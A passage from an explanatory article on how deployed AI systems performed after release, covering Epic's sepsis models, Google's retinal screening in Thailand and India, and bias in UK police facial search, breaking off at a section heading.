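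In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson responded that hospitals using the model had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Evidence about patients is the right kind in principle, because a model with a modest AUC can still prompt useful action. But the 44% matches the result of a before-and-after study that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider prone to bias in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The before-and-after study identified sepsis patients by billing codes. If a new alert makes staff look harder for sepsis, they will record more mild cases, and the death rate per recorded case can fall even if no lives are saved. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

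### Sicker patients and different hospitals

The model's performance also varies with a hospital's patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of version 1 across nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

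A higher sepsis rate does not by itself lower the AUC, so the rate is more likely a sign of how ill a hospital's other patients are. Septic patients are harder to identify in a cancer ward, where many patients have abnormal readings from other causes, than in a healthier population. The researchers offer a similar explanation. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, especially since a hospital with many cancer patients probably has higher levels of the other two as well.

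*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency visits in Houston from 2023. With the same threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 5% of visits, compared with 18% of hospitalisations in Michigan. Sepsis followed within six hours for 7.6% of the alerts. If an alert counted as correct when sepsis occurred at any point in the hospital encounter, the figure rose to 31.4%, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

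Ostermayer and colleagues think the model performed poorly partly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes, probably differed from those in Epic's data. But they did not report the model's accuracy for each group, and they defined sepsis differently from Epic, so readers cannot tell from the Houston results which of these differences mattered.

### Version 2

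Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Version 2 adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

It also predicts a different outcome. Sepsis-3, an international definition published in 2016, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Researchers usually identify the infection from orders for a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and the worsening from a rise of at least two points on a standard organ-failure score. Epic's spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed version 1.

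Documents behind STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Epic supplies the design and the list of inputs, and training on the hospital's records then adjusts the rule the model applies. Two hospitals running version 2 may therefore have different models.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had trained version 2 locally and put it into use. For comparison, they set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

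| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 1 kept running in the background on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site. Epic's own figures also held up much better this time. The company had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and all four systems came close to that range or exceeded it.

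Most alerts were still wrong, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also varied too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

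The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

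Version 2 depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But the Sepsis-3 label requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed does not count as a case. Epic's billing labels had the same weakness. Live alerts may also have prompted some of the orders that made patients count as septic. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four systems had already been using version 1 for alerts, so the comparison cannot show what would happen in a hospital with no sepsis alerts.

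### Three definitions of the same disease

At Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of live alerts by running version 2 without showing anyone the scores. They had trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023, and they compared its predictions for 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024 with three definitions of sepsis. The positive predictive values and warning times below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

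| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row uses the same patients and scores. The model is best at separating SEP-1 cases from other patients, but its alerts are more often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many encounters meet that definition. A hospital concerned with its SEP-1 quality rating and a researcher who uses Sepsis-3 could therefore disagree about how good the model is and both be right.

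The AUC also depends on which patients the test includes. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Most of these patients were at little risk of sepsis, so the model could easily rank them below the septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The mix of patients may also explain part of the variation in Wong and colleagues' results, since the two systems with the highest AUCs, Emory and MetroHealth, had a median stay of only about five hours.

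Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of predictions before treatment and concluded that version 2 did not deteriorate significantly. That holds for Sepsis-3 if the cut-off is the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but with the first lactate test as the cut-off, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, which gives more weight to whether alerts are correct, improved at the same time. This makes the result hard to interpret, but their conclusion still looks too confident.

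All these warning times count back from a formal onset that may come later than a doctor would act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a point 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. The cases did not come from the Epic studies, and reading a case description is easier than noticing a deteriorating patient on a busy ward. Still, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours, warnings may often arrive after an attentive doctor would have started treatment.

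### One score per patient or one per alert

Most of these studies use one score per patient, usually the highest before onset, but staff receive the alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared patient-level and prediction-level evaluation at three hospitals near Boston. They ran version 2 silently, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations.

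The model's AUC was 0.86 when counted by patient, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues then tested how well the model predicted, at every hour of the stay, whether sepsis would begin within the next eight hours. On this hourly test, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

They blame the gap partly on the length of stay. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, while those with sepsis stayed for nearly a week. The model has few chances to raise a false alarm during a short stay. The count by patient also leaves out false alerts that a septic patient triggered more than eight hours before onset. The hourly count has weaknesses too, since its results depend on the time windows the researchers choose.

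Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this because it reduces the total number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. Muting after an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert. Wong and colleagues also found that muting did not make the remaining alerts much more accurate, so a hospital that mutes alerts reduces interruptions but risks missing a warning.

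### One outside test or repeated local ones

After the 2021 study, Habib, Lin and Grant argued for external validation in a journal commentary, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021). A 2025 review, *Transforming sepsis management*, similarly argues that clinicians cannot rely on a model that has done well only in controlled research, because patients, medical practice and data quality differ between hospitals. Outside researchers also do not depend on the developer, they can apply one definition at several hospitals, and hundreds of buyers can use their results.

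Small hospitals would struggle to produce such evidence themselves. In Dutta and colleagues' data, two small critical-access hospitals had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. If a hospital had half of those cases and measured a sensitivity of 60%, its 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so it could not tell a model that catches half of all cases from one that catches 70%.

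Even so, one outside test cannot predict how well the model will work at every hospital. In the nine-hospital comparison, version 1's performance varied between hospitals, although all of them ran the same model. A Michigan study of version 2 tests a model trained on Michigan's patients, which no other hospital uses. Wong and colleagues therefore want each health system to validate the model locally, and note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

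Hospitals that train the model on their own data still need to test it locally, and there is little evidence that the training helps. The version without local training at Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals had an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the four systems that had trained theirs. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model would have performed without local training. Neither study compared the two versions on the same patients.

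The pandemic is the best argument for repeating the test. When COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals in 2020, daily alerts from version 1 rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, EHRIntelligence reported, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The researchers suggested that a change in the patients might have made the model less accurate, although some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were severely ill. Kamran and colleagues cite later work in which the model separated septic from other patients about equally well with and without COVID-19. If so, a yearly check of the AUC might have found nothing unusual, while a daily count of alerts would have revealed the problem at once. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh argues for a hospital body that can give guidance as soon as alert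 numbers rise.

It is less clear how often a hospital should repeat a full validation. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no drift, but the study lasted less than six months. Repeated tests are also harder to interpret once alerts are live, because alerts can prompt the orders that define a case. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The cleanest local test is therefore a silent one before launch. After that, a hospital can monitor the number of alerts continuously and repeat the full validation when that number jumps or the hospital retrains the model.

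Version 1 had the same weights everywhere, so the Michigan result gave every customer a reason to check its own alerts. In August 2025, four years after the study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

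## Google's eye-screening system in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the harm. Google developed a model, now called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), that detects the disease in photographs of the retina. Its accuracy in use has stayed close to what Google measured beforehand, unlike that of the first Epic model. The main problem was that the system rejected some photographs without grading them.

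*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version trained on 128,175 photographs from the United States and India. Eye doctors had graded each photograph three to seven times. The model had to find "referable" disease, meaning retinopathy of at least moderate severity or macular oedema, a swelling in the central part of the retina. On photographs from US clinics that were not used in training, it had an AUC of 0.991. At the threshold intended for screening, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity was 93.4%.

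These figures cover only photographs that specialists considered fully gradable. Gulshan and colleagues excluded 1,158 of the 9,946 US photographs, or about 12%, because of poor quality. In a second test, they kept the poor photographs and counted them as cases to refer, since a patient with an unreadable photograph still needs an examination. Specificity fell to 84.0%, meaning the system would have referred about 16% of readable photographs without referable disease, up from about 7%.

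### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. Most patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. The national screening programme aimed to reach 60% of patients but reached fewer than half each year.

In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues first tested a later version of the model on stored photographs from this programme. Its sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 96.8%, compared with 73.4% for the nurses, technicians and doctors who normally graded the photographs. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.6% against 98.0%. Here too the researchers left out photographs that either the model or the human grader had classed as unreadable,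 which removed 4,595 of the 29,943. They acknowledged that this may have inflated the results.

Google then took the system into clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) regularly visited eleven clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues report that nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually answered within one or two weeks. Some nurses sent suspicious pictures by instant message and heard back within days, or occasionally hours. The new system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

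Google's system often gave no result. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and a nurse at a clinic with a slow connection said that only ten patients were screened in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

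The system helped nurses when it worked. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Nurses also hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

### Refusal as a safeguard

The model estimates whether a photograph is good enough to grade and whether it shows signs of disease. If the estimated quality falls below a threshold, the system does not grade the photograph. Blur or a dark area can hide damage, so grading a poor photograph might give a patient with serious disease an all-clear.

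When the system rejects a blurred photograph, it avoids giving a wrong answer, but somebody still has to find out whether the patient has the disease. Under the old procedure, a specialist would have looked at the photograph and might have been able to read it, whereas the study's original rules required the patient to travel. The system therefore cut the wait from weeks to minutes for patients with clear photographs but left some patients with poor ones worse off than before. Accuracy measured only on gradable images does not capture this harm, and it may even improve if the system rejects more photographs, because the hardest ones drop out of the calculation.

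MIT Technology Review's article attributes the refusals partly to training on high-quality scans. The published figures for the 2016 version support only part of that explanation. Of the development photographs that Gulshan and colleagues checked for quality, 75% were fully gradable, so the developers had plenty of poor ones. The headline accuracy figures, however, came only from fully gradable images. They measured how well the model graded readable photographs, but not how many unreadable ones a busy Thai clinic would produce. In *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, Google later advised developers to use training data that reflect the variety of real patients and of real data quality.

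Many of the refusals may have been correct. In the 2019 study, specialists reviewed photographs on which the model and the regular grader disagreed about readability, and agreed with the model 71% of the time. Making the system less strict would therefore have let through some photographs that nobody could grade reliably. Better photography avoids this trade-off. In a US study reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were ungradable. The eye clinics in that study had more success with AI screening, and the study's leader noted that those clinics used trained photographers, while the primary-care sites relied on medical assistants.

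Google's researchers also stopped automatically referring every patient whose image the system refused to grade. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists instead began to review these images together with the patients' medical records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without changing the model, but it took more of the specialists' time, which the clinics were already short of.

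### The Thai trial

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The trial was published two years after the field study, but it ran alongside the fieldwork, from December 2018 to March 2020. It therefore cannot show how much the system improved because of Beede and colleagues' findings. The documented change during this period was the new rule for ungradable images.

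The trial counted vision-threatening disease, a narrower category than in the earlier tests. This category covers macular oedema and the two most advanced stages of retinopathy, severe and proliferative. The system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the Thai retina specialists who read the same photographs, and their specificity was almost the same (95.4% and 95.5%). A specialist checked every image so that no patient depended on the model alone.

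The system and the checks together led to 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, being referred for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. That is a lot of patients for a country with 200 retina specialists. Yuan and Lee's commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), accepts that the model was accurate but considers the benefits to the health service unproven. The trial did not establish that instant results made patients more likely to keep their appointments, or that the system saved money. Referred patients might also find no specialist available. *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking* (Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and colleagues, 2023) describes the Thai team's later work on a system that combines AI screening with referral tracking, which addresses what happens to patients after the photograph.

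### Routine use in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a hospital group in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, has used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports how well the system worked. About once a quarter, the monitoring team drew roughly 400 photographs at random from those the system had processed, at Aravind and elsewhere. Three graders from a pool of 20 US eye doctors examined each photograph and tried to settle any disagreements. The published analysis covers 4,537 Aravind patients, with one photograph each, from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. For comparison, the trial behind the first US clearance of an AI system for diabetic retinopathy had 900 patients, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

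| Test | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US photographs, 2016 | Moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular oedema | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Stored Thai photographs, 2019 | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Thai clinics, 2018–2020 | Severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Routine use in India, 2019–2023 | Severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema | 95.9% | 94.9% |

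The rows are not strictly comparable because the definitions and model versions differ. Still, they show no sign of the sharp drop in performance that Michigan researchers found in Epic's model. In India, the developer and the deployer had collected the evidence to show that an AI model can keep working after release.

The system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy alone. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but moderate disease also triggers a referral. All 146 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy in the sample therefore met the criteria for referral, and Brant and colleagues report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. By the rule of three, no misses in 146 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with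 disease this advanced, so a 2% miss rate would mean about another 450 people were sent home without a referral.

The system did less well on macular oedema. With these cases included, 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease did not get a referral, or about 15 of the 398 in the sample. If the same rates applied to all 600,000 people screened, the number would be about 2,200. This estimate is rough and probably too high, since the graders saw one eye per patient and some of these people may have been referred because of the other eye. Macular oedema is also hard to judge from an ordinary photograph.

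Several features of the study could make the system look better than it is. The accuracy figures leave out ungradable images, as before. They also leave out images on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably among the most difficult. Many of the researchers worked for Google, its sister company Verily or Aravind, although the graders were outside doctors. The patients came from one state and had an average age of 55. Younger people are less tested, and *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) explains that young retinas often have a bright sheen that a model can mistake for signs of disease. One strength of the study is that the photographs came from three makes of camera, because retrained copies of a model for this task had varied more than expected on an unfamiliar camera.

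### Which photographs remained ungradable

The system could not grade 20.9% of the Indian photographs for retinopathy, about the same share as in the Thai clinics. The specialists found 13.1% of the same photographs ungradable, so the system rejected at least 351 that they could grade. Aravind's staff already took up to three photographs of each eye, and gave patients drops to widen their pupils if none was usable.

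Age made the largest difference. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. Brant and colleagues suggest that older patients more often have clouding inside the eye, as with cataracts, or pupils that do not widen fully, but they could not confirm this because the programme took no photographs of the front of the eye. People over 60 were about twice as likely to go through screening without getting a result, and the sensitivity figure excludes patients who got no result.

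Judging by the reported sensitivity, the system refused to grade about a dozen of the 146 severe or proliferative cases, and these patients qualified for referral because of the refusal. If the hospitals had ignored ungradable photographs, the miss rate among the 146 would have been roughly 8% instead of zero.

The consequences of a refusal depended on where it happened. At Aravind's hospitals, an eye doctor examined every patient anyway, and at its local vision centres, an eye doctor reviewed cases remotely. Its diabetes clinics offered only a photograph and the system's grade, so a refusal there meant the same extra trip that patients faced in Thailand. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could choose its own quality threshold, and a site with a specialist might reasonably choose a different threshold from a site without one.

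### Why specialists regrade healthy-looking photographs

A hospital that waited for complaints, or checked only the patients it had referred, would learn about the system's false alarms but hardly anything about the cases it missed. When the system wrongly refers a healthy person, an eye doctor will discover the mistake at the appointment. A person with diabetic retinopathy who is wrongly told they are healthy goes home, often with no symptoms until the disease is advanced. By the time their sight fails, perhaps years later, nobody may connect it with the screening.

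Specialists can find missed cases by regrading a random sample that includes photographs the system graded as healthy. Suppose a programme has 2,500 known cases, of which the system found 2,425, a sensitivity of 97%. It also has 22,000 photographs presumed healthy. Specialists regrade a random 1,100 of them and find disease in 11, or 1%. That implies about 220 missed cases among the 22,000, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 2,425 / 2,720, or 89%. The drop is large because even a small error rate across so many photographs adds many missed cases.

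In the 2019 Thai study, researchers at first accepted a grade without further checks whenever the model and the human grader agreed. They then had specialists regrade a random 5% of these cases. When they applied the results to the rest, the model's estimated sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, and the human graders' fell from 73.4% to 61.1%. Many of the disputed photographs were ambiguous, and the specialists tended to call doubtful cases diseased, so the corrected figures may be somewhat too low. But the original method could not detect cases that both the model and the human grader missed.

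Epic's labels had a similar flaw, since they depended on a clinician noticing the sepsis. The Indian monitoring avoids this problem because specialists regrade each sampled photograph regardless of what the system or the clinic concluded. The monitoring can still miss disease that a photograph doesn't show, such as disease at the edge of the retina.

However, random sampling is slow to detect a sudden change. The 146 severe or proliferative cases came from about four and a half years of samples, or roughly eight per quarter. If sensitivity suddenly fell to 80%, the graders would expect only one or two misses in the next quarter's sample, which could easily be chance. Statistical drift detection can detect a change in the incoming photographs sooner, but it does not measure whether the grades have become less accurate. Aravind could also regrade more photographs in the months after it installs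 a new camera or Google updates the model, when the risk of a sudden drop is greatest.

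## Police face search in the United Kingdom

When British police have a picture of someone they cannot identify, they can search for the face among about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody, held in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all forces share. The picture usually comes from CCTV, a phone or social media. Police call these searches retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish them from live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports about 25,000 searches a month.

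The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought the search software from Cognitec, so Cognitec is the developer and the police forces are the deployers. As with Epic's sepsis model, the deployers can choose the threshold. In 2024 they raised it because the software was making more mistakes with some groups than with others, but they reversed the decision the next month.

### How a photograph becomes a list of candidates

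A face-search model turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. When an officer submits a picture, the software scores how similar its list is to the list for every stored photograph. It returns the highest-scoring photographs as candidates, ranked by score, and leaves out any that score below a set threshold.

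The score measures how closely two faces resemble each other, so two different people can score highly. In the British test, a pair of identical twins scored as highly against each other as two photographs of one person typically do.

To measure false positives, the US standards agency NIST runs searches for people who are not in the database. The false-positive rate is the share of these searches that return any face at or above the similarity threshold. With no threshold, the rate is 100%, because every search returns the most similar stored face.

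One threshold can produce different rates in different groups. Suppose two strangers from group A have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above it, and two strangers from group B have a four-in-a-million chance, perhaps because the model has learned fewer of the details that distinguish faces in group B. If p is that chance and N is the number of stored photographs from the group, then:

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

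This assumes that comparisons are independent and that false matches occur only within a group. With 30,000 photographs from each group, the rates are about 3% for A and 11% for B. With 300,000 from each, they are 26% and 70%.

### The Gender Shades audits

Several years earlier, researchers had found large differences between groups in another kind of face software, which classifies a face as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) audited three such commercial products. The researchers first examined two existing collections of test faces, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, so a product could do badly on them and still get a good average score.

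Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and counted the errors separately by skin type and sex. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies released new versions.

| Company | Error for lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, retest |
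|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that were not in the first audit. Amazon's product had an error rate of 31.4% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's had 22.5%. This suggests that the companies in the first audit improved because their results had been published, and not simply because the whole industry was getting better. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so the retest cannot show how much of the gain came from better coverage.

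These percentages do not apply to police searches, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding them in a database. But counting errors by skin type and sex together also mattered for the British software.

### The test of the police software

The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023 and published the report in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test and described it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, and mixed their pictures with nearly 180,000 custody photographs, about 30,000 from each of six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had another photograph in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not.

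With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it would easily have met a specification that required only this result. The differences appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database. The first row below gives sensitivity, the share of people in the database whom the software found, and the other rows give false-positive rates.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
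|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
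| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, a ratio reported in the press. That ratio is uncertain because the 0.1% rate for white women represents only about one search. It falls to 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The rate for Black women is also uncertain because it comes from 60 people, with a range of about 5% to 15% based on the laboratory's standard error. Even 5% is far above the rate for white people of either sex.

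Counting by ethnicity alone would have hidden a large difference between Black women and Black men, whose combined rate at 0.80 was 5.5%. The rate also varied by age. It was 0.1% for people aged 42 or over and 2.2% to 5.2% in the younger groups.

At a strict threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but missed more people. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people, so the strict threshold replaced unequal false matches with unequal missed ones. For someone in the database, a missed match is usually much less harmful than a false one, although a victim of crime might weigh the two differently.

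### Who gets a false match

The risk from a false positive falls on someone in the database, whom the police may start to investigate for resembling the person in the submitted picture. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the mix of pictures that police submit also affects who gets a false match.

The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70. If police submitted equal numbers of pictures from all six groups, 37% of the top false candidates would be Black women and 4% would be white men. If the pictures matched the makeup of people arrested, about 1% Black women and 69% white men, the figures would be 9% and 29%. Black women would still be heavily over-represented relative to their share of searches, but white men would be the largest group of false candidates. The laboratory concluded that the choice of pictures can affect fairness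 more than the software's bias does.

The make-up of the real database could also change the rates. If it followed the same arrest numbers, it would hold about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database, and more than 400 times as many of white men. More stored faces mean more chances of a false match, so false positives could be more common for everyone in real searches than in the test, and the gap between these two groups could be smaller.

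### A stricter threshold, for a month

The authorities had some warning before this test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested an upgraded version of the search in 2022. The upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but it had more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups.

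Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The next month it reversed the decision, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

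Neither percentage measures how many candidates were the right person, so the number of useful leads police lost is unknown. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the genuine matches. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' photographs, most of the candidates that disappeared must have been wrong. But CCTV pictures are often much worse, and a blurred picture of the right person may get a low score, so the higher threshold may also have removed many real suspects. The police could have measured the loss by recording how many candidates their staff confirmed at each setting.

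The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the same national database, or 1.5%. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* links the low figure to image quality. The Scottish and English counts may use different definitions of a match, so comparing them cannot show what share of the 56% was wrong.

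The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match.

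### What the Home Office and the police replied

The Home Office said the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances". Its main defence was that the software never makes the decision. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks them again, and the police must look for other evidence before acting. After the test, forces reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office also bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the search.

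Because operators check the matches, police can reasonably accept a lower threshold than a fully automatic system could use. If an operator can dismiss a wrong candidate in a minute, a few extra candidates may be acceptable when the aim is to find a violent offender. But the laboratory did not test the operators, so its results do not measure how many false matches they catch. Their task is also harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has selected the most similar faces from millions. If operators miss the same share of false matches in every group, the groups with more false matches will still face more mistaken investigations.

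Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. A false match can harm someone even without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a different system, which uses live cameras, wrongly identified him.

The people meant to oversee the police learned of the problem late. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data-protection regulator, said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had heard about the bias only the previous week, more than a year after police chiefs did. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place". In an answer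 to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that the Home Office, as the system's provider, had commissioned the test so that forces could check whether they were meeting their equality duties.

### Why the error rates differ

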